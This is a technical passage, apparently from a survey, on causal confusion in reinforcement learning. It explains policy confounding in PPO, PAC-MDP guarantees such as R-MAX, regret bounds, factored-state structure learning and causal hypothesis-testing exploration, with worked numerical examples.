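Even a perfect agent would score slightly less in the altered environments because the shortest path is longer in each of them, as Suau (2024) notes in *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments. This small, steady gap cannot account for PPO's fall. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns off-policy, continued to perform well in the altered environments, which confirms that agents could solve them from the same kind of input.

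The fall in return shows that the agents failed to generalize, but something other than ignoring the signal could have caused the failure. Suau and colleagues therefore checked whether the PPO networks had stopped using the signal in the Frozen T-Maze. They took the last 10 observations the agent had received, changed the signal from green to purple and left everything else unchanged. They then measured how much the network's action probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

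Before training, changing the signal made almost no difference, with divergences of about one in a million. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell, near the end of the maze. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Over the same period, the signal became more important in the starting cell, where the agent chooses its route. The trained network used the signal for the first move and then relied on the agent's location, as the theory predicts.

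This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the experimenters changed the signal directly and kept everything else fixed. The signal was also still in the network's input, which rules out the possibility that it had become unavailable. In 2025, Suau ran a similar test on Diversion with agents trained on raw action values, without the usual adjustment for the average value of a state. After 10,000 steps, these agents had learned to ignore the row.

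It is less clear how often this happens outside such small environments. Suau and colleagues designed the three environments to expose the problem, and they say that its extent in more realistic settings is "beyond the scope" of their paper. They argue that researchers should still worry when standard methods fail at such simple tasks, and they cite earlier reports of similar behaviour in larger environments. The argument has some force, but the simplicity of the tasks may also make the problem worse. In a small maze with no random disturbances, a settled agent repeats its path almost exactly, so its location is a nearly perfect proxy for the signal. An environment with more disturbances might push the agent off its path often enough to keep the signal useful.

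Suau warns against assuming that the thesis's results apply to the real world. The analysis assumes that the state is already described by meaningful variables, such as location or possession of a key, which may not be available in practice. Suau also argues that policy confounding can affect learned models of an environment as well as policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model learned by MuZero, an algorithm that plans ahead in games, becomes less accurate for policies that differ more from the one that collected its data. Suau cites this as evidence of policy confounding, although a lack of data about those policies could have the same effect.

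### Why lookup tables escape this problem

An agent that stores its values in a lookup table does not forget in this way. Diversion has only 14 positions, so a table could hold separate action values for each. If the agent explores both rows and then settles on the top one, it keeps updating the top row's entries while the bottom row's stay as they were. The agent can still use those entries if a diversion later sends it to the bottom row. In a neural network, the same weights produce the values for both rows, so training on the top row can change what the network does in the bottom one.

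Some tabular methods merge states that appear equivalent, which could in principle cause the same problem. But Suau and colleagues point out that these methods normally merge states before the agent learns its policy, so the policy cannot make an important variable look redundant.

This protection is limited to tasks small enough for a table, and a table preserves only what the agent has already learned. If the agent never enters the bottom row, the entries for that row keep their initial values no matter how long the agent trains on the top row.

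## What a PAC-MDP guarantee promises

Even an agent with a lookup table depends on how it explores. For tasks small enough for a table, theorists have designed algorithms that explore systematically, and have proved limits on how often these algorithms act badly. The PAC-MDP guarantee is one such limit, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Lyle and colleagues found that algorithms with this guarantee can still become causally confused, which is less surprising given that the guarantee only limits how often they act badly.

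### Counting the bad steps

An agent that knows nothing about its task cannot act well from the start. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked on how many steps it acts clearly worse than optimally. Let V*(sₜ) be the value of the best possible policy from the state the agent occupies at step t, and let Vₜ(sₜ) be the value of the algorithm's own policy from that state. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t at which

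Vₜ(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

The user chooses the tolerance ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the best policy from the current state is worth 6. The step then counts as bad if the algorithm's policy is worth less than 5.5. Both values are expectations, so bad luck alone does not make a step bad. The algorithm's value also includes later gains from what it is about to learn, so an exploratory step is not automatically bad.

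Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define an algorithm as PAC-MDP if, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the number of bad steps is below some polynomial in

S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The "probably" in the name refers to δ, the permitted chance of failure, and the "approximately" refers to ε. The last quantity, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to care about: 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

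This limit is the same whether the agent runs for a million steps or a billion. But the definition does not restrict when the bad steps happen or how bad they are. Strehl and colleagues contrast this with PAC learning in its original setting, classification, where the learner makes all its mistakes during training and then produces a good rule. A PAC-MDP agent has no separate training phase, and it could make one of its permitted mistakes after a very long period of good behaviour.

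### How R-MAX explores

R-MAX is a particularly simple algorithm with this guarantee. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, designed it for games against an opponent, and an MDP is the special case in which the opponent has no choices to make. The version that Strehl and colleagues analyse works as follows for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Give every pair of a state and an action a visit count of zero and a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible.
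2. In the current state, take the action with the highest value.
3. If the agent has tried this pair fewer than m times before, add one to its count and record the reward and the next state.
4. When a count reaches m, treat the pair as known. Use its m records to estimate its average reward R̂ and the probabilities T̂ of its next states. Then recalculate the value of every known pair from the equation below, leaving all unknown pairs at 1/(1 − γ).
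5. Go back to step 2.

The equation for known pairs is

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

The agent always plans with a complete model of its environment, but part of the model is fictitious. In it, any action the agent has tried fewer than m times in a given state leads to the maximum reward forever. This is called optimism under uncertainty. If an unfamiliar action is as good as the model suggests, the agent benefits from taking it, and if not, m attempts are enough to correct the model. Researchers had long used optimistic starting values as a practical trick, and Brafman and Tennenholtz justified them formally. In Diversion, R-MAX would send the agent into the bottom row even after it had found the best path along the top, because the untried moves there would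 still have the maximum value.

An optimistic agent may still leave some actions untried. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has found a place where it receives a reward of 0.1 on every step, which is worth 1 in total. In its model, an untried action 21 unrewarded steps away is worth 0.9²¹ × 10, or about 1.09, so the agent goes to try it. If the action is 22 steps away, it is worth only about 0.98, so the agent stays where it is and may never try it. This is correct behaviour by the standard of the guarantee, because nothing the agent could find there would be worth more, after discounting, than staying.

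### Why the bad steps run out

The proof compares the agent's model with the real environment. If m is large enough, then with high probability the model is nearly accurate for known pairs. It overestimates the value of unknown ones. The agent's estimate of its plan's value is therefore at least about as high as V*.

The argument looks at the next H steps, where H is about 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithmic factor, so that rewards further ahead hardly matter. If the agent is unlikely to reach an unknown pair in those steps, events will almost always unfold as they do in the model. The agent will then collect about as much reward as it expects, so its policy is near-optimal. If it is fairly likely to reach an unknown pair, it may be acting badly, but it has a good chance of learning something.

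Strehl and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of ε(1 − γ)/2 of reaching an unknown pair. Reaching one can lower the agent's return by at most 2/(1 − γ) compared with what its model predicts, so below this threshold the expected loss is less than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the threshold is 5%. There are SA pairs and each stays unknown for only m visits, so the agent can make at most SA × m visits to unknown pairs. After that, it can no longer act badly for this reason.

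The agent does not need to know whether it is exploring or exploiting. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this property "implicit explore or exploit" and note that an agent may play an optimal policy without knowing that it is optimal.

The bound on the number of bad steps is the product of three quantities, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- the number of pairs, SA
- the visits needed to know each pair, m ≈ S / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)
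- the steps needed for each such visit, about 1 / (ε(1 − γ)²)

Multiplying them gives the bound that Strehl and colleagues state for R-MAX:

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

The corridor with the key and the door has 14 states and two actions, which makes 28 state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each pair needs about 140,000 visits and each visit may take 100 steps, so the bound is about 392 million bad steps. This is far more than the task requires, since every move in the corridor has a fixed result and one try of each would be enough. The bound has to hold for the hardest environment of that size, and Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too conservative for those found in practice.

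### Other algorithms and sharper bounds

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), a predecessor of R-MAX. An E3 agent works out whether it can still explore efficiently, and if it cannot, it switches to the best policy in its learned model. Model-based interval estimation, a later algorithm, puts confidence intervals around its estimates and plans with the most favourable values inside them. Its optimism therefore fades gradually as visits accumulate, with no sharp line between known and unknown.

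Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, does without an explicit model of the environment. It stores an action value for each pair, starting high, and lowers it only when the average result of m tries is clearly worse than the stored value. Its bound is

SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

This bound grows more slowly with the number of states than the R-MAX bound but scales worse with the other quantities. For the corridor, it is 2.8 billion steps. With the same γ and ε, delayed Q-learning has a smaller bound than R-MAX only in tasks with more than 100 states.

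An agent can satisfy the guarantee without learning in detail how its environment works. A full description of the transitions takes about S²A numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Kakade proved that on some tasks, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows with SA. He took the gap between this and the S²A upper bound as a hint that an agent can act near-optimally without an accurate model. Delayed Q-learning confirmed this, and Strehl and colleagues note that its m is much smaller than the number of samples needed to estimate the transition probabilities accurately.

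Theorists have since narrowed the gap between what algorithms achieve and what is possible. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, although the upper bound assumes that each action has only a few possible next states. Kakade's count is still in use, and *EUBRL* (2025) proves a bound on it for a Bayesian algorithm.

Much recent work measures regret instead. In a task divided into episodes of H steps, the regret is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the agent's policy, added up over all K episodes. It therefore takes account of how bad each mistake is, which Kakade's count does not. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called UCB-VI, which replaces R-MAX's threshold with a bonus for each pair that shrinks as the agent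 visits it more often. In its simpler form, the bonus is proportional to H/√N after N visits. With a more refined bonus that also uses the variance of the estimated values, the regret is at most about

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. This rate is the best possible, but the second term is larger until K reaches about S³AH³. For a task the size of the corridor with H = 10, this is about 5.5 million episodes. Later algorithms aim to shorten this initial period.

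Some authors use "PAC" for a different guarantee, that the algorithm outputs a policy within ε of optimal after a set number of episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the smallest achievable number of episodes for a table-based learner as about SAH³/ε². For the corridor with H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 28,000 episodes, or 280,000 steps. This figure is not directly comparable with the 392 million above, because the two guarantees differ.

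Low regret and a finite number of mistakes are partly in conflict. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can make only a limited number of ε-sized mistakes on every task and also keep its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. A choice between two slot machines shows why. To keep expected regret low in every possible case, a player has to return to the worse-looking machine again and again, in case the first impression was wrong. If the machine really is worse, each return is a mistake. A player with a fixed allowance of mistakes has to stop checking at some point. R-MAX does something similar when it stops recording a pair after m visits. (Dann and colleagues also propose a stronger guarantee that covers every ε at once.)

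### More variables, more states

All these bounds are polynomial in the number of states S, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles S and quadruples the R-MAX bound. The table shows the effect with two actions, γ = 0.9, and ε = 1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Yes-or-no variables | States | R-MAX bound, in steps | Time at a million steps per second |
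|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 × 10⁸ | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 × 10¹² | 24 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 70,000 years |

A variable increases the amount of experience the agent needs even if it has nothing to do with the task. If a lamp flickers on and off in the background, a table has one entry for each state with the lamp on and another for the same state with the lamp off, and the agent has to learn both from scratch. This keeps it from wrongly assuming that the two are alike, but makes learning very slow.

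Brafman and Tennenholtz recognized the problem in 2002. They expected the number of states in practical environments to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and wrote that a convergence time polynomial in the number of states was "not likely to be a useful practical guarantee". Modern rates are sharper but do not solve the problem. With 20 variables, two actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, the best possible rate for a tabular method still comes to about 2 billion episodes.

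This is why practical learners generalize across states. Theory can cover such learners too, if we make further assumptions. Strehl and colleagues mention that sample complexity can fall exponentially when the environment has a suitable structure, such as a factored state in which each variable depends on only a few others. Steier gives a rate of about d³H⁴/ε² episodes for learners that use d features, regardless of the number of states. With 20 features, this is 80 million episodes instead of 2 billion.

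But that result assumes that the rewards and transitions are linear functions of features known in advance. Steier warns that applying it to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. A causally confused agent relies on the wrong features, so a guarantee that assumes good ones offers it little protection.

### What the guarantee covers

A PAC-MDP guarantee concerns the value of the agent's behaviour, in the MDP where it is learning, from the states it reaches. It leaves the following open:

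- How accurate the agent's model is elsewhere. Kakade states that the agent need not find a near-optimal policy from every state, only act near-optimally from those it "happens to visit". Brafman and Tennenholtz likewise note that their result holds even if the agent never encounters some states.
- Which features matter. Strehl and colleagues define a mistake by the quality of the policy, not by errors of prediction. An agent that earns nearly the maximum makes no mistakes in this sense, whichever variables it relies on.
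- What happens when conditions change. The definition compares the agent with the best policy for one fixed set of transition probabilities and rewards. If someone alters these after training, the comparison no longer applies.
- Losses smaller than ε. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm can satisfy a PAC bound and still fall short of the optimum by ε/2 in every episode. They add that many such algorithms stop learning once they have found a policy that is good enough.

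The restriction to states the agent reaches can also hide a serious error. Suppose an agent walks through a one-way door into a room where it can never earn any reward. Walking through may count as a bad step, but from then on V* is zero, so everything the agent does in the room is optimal. The count of bad steps stays low even though the agent has lost all its future reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept such losses as unavoidable for an agent without prior knowledge, and say that their results are mainly of interest for environments where every state remains reachable from every other.

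The guarantee applies to an algorithm that keeps learning, so it may not hold for a fixed copy of the policy deployed after training. When an R-MAX agent reaches an unfamiliar state, it still has optimistic values for the actions there and can explore them. A fixed copy would follow the same values but could not correct them, so it might repeat a worthless action indefinitely.

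## Why the guarantee does not exclude spurious correlations

An agent with a PAC-MDP guarantee can act almost perfectly in the states it visits while knowing very little about the rest of its environment. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle and colleagues formalized the problem of identifying causal structure in an MDP and found that such agents can become causally confused when exploration is insufficient. Even an algorithm that explores systematically, such as R-MAX, can explore enough to earn reward without exploring enough to find out what produces it.

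The paper's abstract gives this result without the argument for it. The example below is a reconstruction of how an algorithm can satisfy its guarantee and still fail to identify the cause of its reward. It does not come from Lyle and colleagues.

### No reason to look next door

An R-MAX agent starts in the first of two adjoining rooms. The first room has one button, a red square. The second room, one move away, has a blue square and a red circle. Pressing a square gives a reward of 0.95, while pressing a circle or moving gives 0. Colour does not affect the reward. The agent is told how to move between the rooms but not the reward for pressing any button. The discount factor is 0.9 and no reward can exceed 1, so the agent gives every untried press the highest possible value, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

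1. Pressing the red square looks worth 10. Going next door to press an untried button looks worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent presses the red square.
2. After m presses, it treats the red square as known. The button has paid 0.95 every time, so staying is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5.
3. Going next door still looks worth at most 9, so the agent stays and presses the red square for as long as it runs.

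The agent is right to stay at the red square. The blue square also gives a reward of 0.95, but the agent would lose a step getting there, so moving is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, compared with 9.5 for staying. Even a button that gave a reward of 1 on every press would not make up for the lost step. Pressing the red square is the best choice from the first step, so the number of bad steps is zero.

Yet the agent's data fit several explanations of the reward equally well:

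| Button | If shape decides | If colour decides | If only red squares pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue square | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The last column matches a mistake that Gupta and colleagues describe, in which an agent attributes a reward to two things occurring together when only one of them matters. Pressing the red square again will never show which of the three explanations is correct. This does not violate the guarantee, because the best action in the first room is the same under all three.

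If squares gave a reward of 0.8, staying would be worth only 8, and the agent would go next door because moving there might be worth 9. It would press both buttons there, find that only the square gives a reward, and learn that shape matters. An agent with a less rewarding first room therefore learns more about its rewards. In general, an agent that earns r per step will walk d steps to an untried button only if γᵈ is greater than r.

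R-MAX explores more here than the guarantee requires. With a tolerance of ε = 1, a step counts as a mistake only if the agent's policy is worth over 1 less than the best one. Going next door is worth at most 9, so an agent that stays and gets 8 makes no mistakes, whatever rewards the other buttons give. A different algorithm could therefore satisfy the PAC-MDP definition without ever trying the other buttons.

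If R-MAX also has to learn the moves, as it normally does, the doorway itself looks worth 10 and the agent goes through it, but it may come back without pressing either button. Suppose one try is enough to make an action known (m = 1) and the agent chooses at random between equally promising actions. In the second room, the two buttons and the way back are all untried, so the agent has a one in three chance of going straight back. It then knows the route, the second room looks worth 9, and the agent settles on the red square. With a larger m, it would enter the second room more often and be very unlikely to leave both buttons untried.

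### From ignorance to confusion

So far the agent has learned nothing about the second room, but it is not confused. Its lookup table has separate entries for the buttons there, and these still hold their starting value of 10. If someone moves the agent to the second room while it is still learning, it will try both buttons and settle on the blue square.

Confusion becomes possible when a learner uses features to predict what untried buttons pay. A simple linear model might predict the reward as

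w_c × red + w_s × square

where each feature is 1 if the button has it and 0 otherwise. The model trains only on the red square, so any two weights that add up to 0.95 fit the data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts both weights by the same amount if they start at zero, and ends with 0.475 for each. The model then predicts 0.475 for both buttons in the second room, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

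If the designer encodes red as 2 instead of 1, gradient descent adjusts the colour weight twice as fast as the shape weight, and ends with w_c = 0.38 and w_s = 0.19. The model still predicts the red square's value exactly, since 2 × 0.38 + 0.19 = 0.95. But it predicts 0.76 for the red circle and 0.19 for the blue square, so an agent that starts in the second room will press the red circle and earn nothing. If the agent is still learning, it will soon correct the error, but a fixed copy of its policy would press the red circle forever and lose rewards worth 9.5.

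The preference for colour came from the encoding, since nothing the agent observed favoured colour over shape. R-MAX's guarantee applies only to tabular models, so it does not extend to this model even if R-MAX collected all the training data.

### When the evidence does not exist

If every button in a building is either a red square or a blue circle, an agent could press each one a million times without learning whether colour or shape matters, because the two always go together in the states it can reach. Better exploration would not help here, unlike in the two rooms, where the evidence was one step away.

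*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the state of a door determines both the reward and the state of a light. An agent that ignores causality is likely to infer that the light leads to the reward, and to learn a policy as if it controlled the light. If the light later stops working, the policy can fail catastrophically. As long as the light matches the door perfectly, the agent cannot observe which of the two the reward depends on. It could observe this if the light sometimes failed during training.

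Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes this problem in an experiment with images of a simulated running robot. The aim was to learn a representation that would still work when the background colour changed. A single training environment could not show whether it was safe to ignore the background, and the learned representation appeared to include the background. With two environments with different backgrounds, the same method made better predictions on new backgrounds than a model simply trained on the combined data.

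Whether evidence is unexplored or unreachable affects when an agent will fail. If the agent has merely not explored the second room, it can fail as soon as someone starts it there, even though the environment is unchanged. In the building with only red squares and blue circles, relying on colour causes no failures until someone changes the building, for example by installing a blue square. The agent cannot prepare for this change by itself, so its designer has to vary the training environment or tell it which features matter.

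### Guarantees for learning which variables matter

One stronger requirement is that the agent learn how the variables in a factored state affect one another. Theorists usually represent these effects with a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph that shows which current variables, called parents, determine each variable's next value under each action. For example, a battery's next charge level might depend only on its current level and whether it is plugged in.

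*Efficient exploration and learning of structure in factored-state MDPs* (Diuk, Littman and Strehl) lists versions of E3, R-MAX and interval estimation that use such networks. These algorithms' bounds on the number of bad steps depend on the size of the network's probability tables, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. But the designer has to supply the graph. If the designer wrongly enters colour as a parent instead of shape, the guarantee no longer applies, and the error will not show while the agent stays in the first room.

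*Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) removed the need to supply the graph. Its method, SLF-Rmax, learns the graph during a single long run without resets and is still provably efficient. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) introduced a faster algorithm, Met-Rmax, which assumes that no variable has more than D parents and that the designer knows D. With 20 variables and D = 3, there are 1,140 possible parent sets for each variable and action.

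Met-Rmax treats each parent set as a rival forecaster, like competing meteorologists on different television stations. To predict a variable's next value, it does the following:

1. It collects a prediction from every remaining candidate. If any candidate lacks enough data, the algorithm answers "I don't know" and observes the outcome.
2. If all the predictions agree to within ε, it answers with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
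3. If they disagree, it answers "I don't know", observes the outcome and compares the squared errors of the candidates that disagreed.
4. When two candidates have disagreed often enough, it drops the one with the larger total error.

This follows the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework. KWIK requires that, with high probability, every prediction is accurate and the learner outputs "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The planner then treats unknown outcomes optimistically, as R-MAX does.

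The number of extra observations needed to choose among k candidates is roughly proportional to k for Met-Rmax and to k² for SLF-Rmax. With 1,140 candidates, this makes Met-Rmax's bound about 1,000 times smaller. Met-Rmax's bound on bad steps grows with the number of variables, n, as nᴰ⁺³. With D = 3, going from 10 to 20 variables multiplies this bound by 64 and the R-MAX bound by about a million. Adding an irrelevant variable, such as a flickering lamp, to 20 others raises the Met-Rmax bound by about a third but quadruples the R-MAX bound.

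In a simulated stock-trading task, Met-Rmax accumulated reward about as fast as an algorithm that was given the correct graph, and faster than SLF-Rmax. The comparison somewhat favours Met-Rmax, because Diuk and colleagues tuned it for this task but used the earlier paper's settings for the other algorithms. They also applied the method to a robot that has to learn which sensor readings, such as the colour or texture of the floor, predict how it will move.

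For the button problem, the main benefit of Met-Rmax is that it can detect when it lacks the data to make a prediction. These algorithms typically assume that the rewards are known and the transitions are not, so suppose that pressing a square lights a lamp and the agent is given the reward for a lit lamp, 0.95. After enough presses of the red square, the candidate that uses colour and the one that uses shape both predict that pressing it will light the lamp. But the colour candidate has no data on blue buttons, and the shape candidate has none on circles. For each button in the second room, one of the two therefore cannot make a prediction, so Met-Rmax outputs "I don't know" where the linear model would guess.

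Met-Rmax may never identify the correct candidate. Diuk and colleagues note that when the remaining candidates agree, the algorithm can predict accurately without identifying which of them is correct. An agent that has no reason to leave the first room will keep both candidates indefinitely, and so will an agent in the building with only red squares and blue circles. Choosing one of the surviving graphs as the causal structure would then be a guess. The algorithm in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) similarly drops parent sets that are inconsistent with the data and plans optimistically with the rest, so it too can perform well without settling on one graph.

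### Assuming that a missing cause is costly

*Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2011) removes the need to know D but makes stronger assumptions about the environment. One is ergodicity, which here means that every state is reachable from every other whatever policy the agent follows, so the agent cannot stay in one room forever. If every combination of variable values counts as a state, the assumption also rules out a building where colour and shape always match.

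The guarantee also assumes that an agent always loses a noticeable amount of reward if its model lacks a parent of any variable. Let U* be the best possible average reward per step. If the agent plans T steps ahead with such a model, its average reward must be below U* − 3ε, whatever state it starts in. An agent that earns more than this from some starting state therefore cannot have a model that lacks a parent.

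This inference fails in the first room, where an agent that plans using colour alone earns the same reward as one that uses shape. Chakraborty and Stone believe that in most practical tasks it may not be hard to guess a horizon long enough to satisfy or nearly satisfy the condition. They also report better results than Met-Rmax on two benchmark tasks. But the condition is doubtful for a variable that matters only in rare emergencies. Unless these emergencies are frequent enough to lower the average reward by 3ε, a model without the variable can still come close to the maximum.

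The condition allows a model with all the true parents and a spurious one. The algorithm deals with this separately by looking for the smallest model that no larger one improves on, which removes a variable if the data show that it is redundant. When colour and shape always match, either one predicts as well as both together, so a preference for small models gives no reason to choose shape over colour.

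### Exploring before there is a reward

In reward-free exploration, the agent first gathers data without receiving any reward, so it cannot settle for a good one. Someone then specifies a reward function, and the agent has to find a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. Since the reward function is unknown during exploration, the data must be good enough for any reward function. Steier credits Jin and colleagues with formalizing this setting in 2020.

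The agent would then have to find out what the buttons in the second room do, because the eventual reward might depend on lighting the lamp there. It would learn that the blue square lights the lamp and the red circle does not. These data would contain evidence that shape matters and colour does not, but the guarantee covers planning from a table, not what a network trained on the data learns.

According to Steier, this preparation multiplies the number of episodes a table-based learner needs by S, the number of states. The corridor with the key and the door has 14 states, so the 28,000 episodes mentioned earlier would become about 392,000. With 20 yes-or-no variables, roughly 2 billion episodes would be multiplied by about a million.

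Even this guarantee does not require the agent to learn about every reachable state, because it still measures success by reward. For example, a building might have a room that no policy can reach in more than one episode out of a hundred. If an episode has 10 steps and each reward is at most 1, the room can add at most 0.1 to the expected return. An agent with a tolerance of ε = 1 can therefore ignore the room, even if it contains the only blue square in the building. Reward-free exploration makes the agent look in places that could matter for some reward, but the agent may still miss rare evidence, and it cannot find evidence that the environment does not contain.

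### Learning from several environments

In *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) extend the reward-free approach to a large, possibly infinite set of environments that share some causal relations. They compare these relations to the laws of motion, which hold in many physical settings. The agent learns from a finite number of the environments and must then plan for any task in any of the others without further practice.

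Their algorithm estimates which dependencies are common to all the training environments, uses these to build a shared model of the transitions, and plans with that model. If red buttons light the lamp in some buildings and not in others, colour is not part of the common structure. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The agent has a generative model, which lets it set the state before each transition instead of having to reach that state by acting.
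- Each variable depends on at most Z others in the common structure.
- The common structure explains a significant part of how every environment behaves.
- The training environments are diverse enough that any dependency they all have also holds in the rest.
- Influences specific to single environments average out across the training environments.

The generative model lets the agent try both unexplored and unreachable states. The agent can try a blue square without walking to the second room, even if the building has no blue squares, as long as the simulator accepts that state. This is an intervention on the features, which an ordinary online agent cannot perform. Assuming access to a generative model is reasonable for some simulators but not for a robot in a real building.

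Mutti and colleagues prove that observational data alone are enough to identify the common structure. Causes come before their effects, so every arrow must run from a current variable to a later one, and the learner only has to decide which arrows exist. The data must still contain the right combinations of values, so this result does not contradict the button example. If colour and shape match in every record, no statistical test can show which of them the lamp depends on. Mutti and colleagues therefore say their results carry over to fixed datasets only with additional assumptions about coverage.

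The number of samples needed to find the graph grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Planning well in new environments takes many more samples, and the bound contains the factor n⁵ᶻ⁺³, where n is now the number of values each variable can take. With yes-or-no variables and Z = 3, this factor alone is about 262,000. Some error also remains however much the agent practises, because each new environment can have its own dynamics.

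The diversity assumption makes the designer responsible for choosing suitable training environments. If red buttons light the lamp in every training building, the algorithm will include colour in the common structure, even if buildings elsewhere are wired differently. Mutti and colleagues assume that the training environments are suitable "by design" and leave how to choose them to future work.

Lyle's thesis includes a related result for learned representations. It bounds the prediction error in a new environment by

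δ + 2LW

Here δ is a bound on the learned model's error, L measures how sharply the dynamics can change between states with similar representations, and W is the distance between the states visited in the two environments, measured in the representation. W can be large even if the robot moves in the same way, because the representation may keep a changed background colour. If the representation drops everything specific to an environment, there is no extra error in new ones. The theorem assumes that states with the same representation behave alike in both environments. Lyle acknowledges that it is harder to guarantee a suitable representation for new environments when the learner has to extract it from images than when it can select from a list of variables.

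Da Costa Cunha and colleagues state that a policy is robust to distribution shifts if its model identifies the causal predictors and uses only those, but finding them is the difficulty in the button example. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a method for computing which variables in a factored MDP are causes, and uses them to build smaller models. The method currently has to analyse the whole MDP first, so it avoids the exploration problem by assuming a complete model. The paper suggests using reinforcement learning to approximate this step, but the result would then again depend on which states the agent explores.

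## Exploration designed to refute a causal hypothesis

An agent with no reward to gain from the second room could still go there to find out whether colour or shape matters. Such a causal hypothesis test is behaviour the agent chooses because rival causal hypotheses predict different results for it. Researchers have built such tests into both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. A test can break a spurious correlation that ordinary exploration would leave in place, but the agent usually has to give up some reward to run it.

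### The basic procedure

A hypothesis specifies which state variables determine the reward, and how. An agent can test a set of hypotheses as follows:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits the data so far.
2. Look for reachable states where the remaining hypotheses predict different rewards.
3. Go to one of these states and take the action they disagree about.
4. Observe the reward.
5. Discard the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly, and repeat until the rest agree.

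In the button example, the agent would go next door and press the blue square. If the reward is 0.95, shape determines the reward. If there is no reward, the agent also has to press the red circle to find out whether colour determines the reward or only red squares give one. Met-Rmax already compares and discards hypotheses in this way, but it doesn't seek out states where their predictions differ.

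Each of n candidate variables may or may not matter, so there are 2ⁿ hypotheses about which ones do. A test with two possible results splits the hypotheses into two groups and rules out one group, so no such test is guaranteed to eliminate more than half. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 hypotheses, and the agent needs at least 20 perfectly informative tests to single one out. If each test could rule out only one hypothesis, the agent might need over a million. Noise raises the minimum to about 72 tests on average if each result is wrong 20% of the time, even when every test splits the hypotheses evenly.

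These figures count only subsets of variables. "Both must be present" and "either is enough" are different rules that use the same two variables, so the agent may need further tests to choose between them.

A laboratory experimenter could paint the red square blue and leave everything else unchanged. The agent can set a feature only through its actions, so it has to walk to a button that is already blue, which changes the room as well as the colour. If the blue square then gives no reward, the room could be the reason. An agent that includes the room as a possible cause has eight subsets of features to consider instead of four, and would need a red square in the second room to tell whether the colour or the room made the difference.

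### What a test costs

Suppose one press is enough to learn how much reward a button gives. The table shows the total discounted reward of an agent that goes next door, presses the blue square first and then does the best it can. Staying with the red square gives a total of 9.5 in every case.

| True rule | What the agent does next door | Value | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape decides | Keeps pressing the blue square | 8.550 | 0.950 |
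| Colour decides | Tries the blue square, then keeps pressing the red circle | 7.695 | 1.805 |
| Only red squares pay | Tries both buttons, then goes back | 6.233 | 3.267 |

Running the test loses the agent reward whichever rule is true. Information is useful to a reward maximizer only if it could lead to a better decision, and here the best decision in the first room is the same under all three rules, so even an agent that planned perfectly for everything it might learn would not run the test. The designer has to reward the test separately, for example with a bonus for the first press of the blue square. If shape decides, the bonus must exceed 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, because it arrives one step late.

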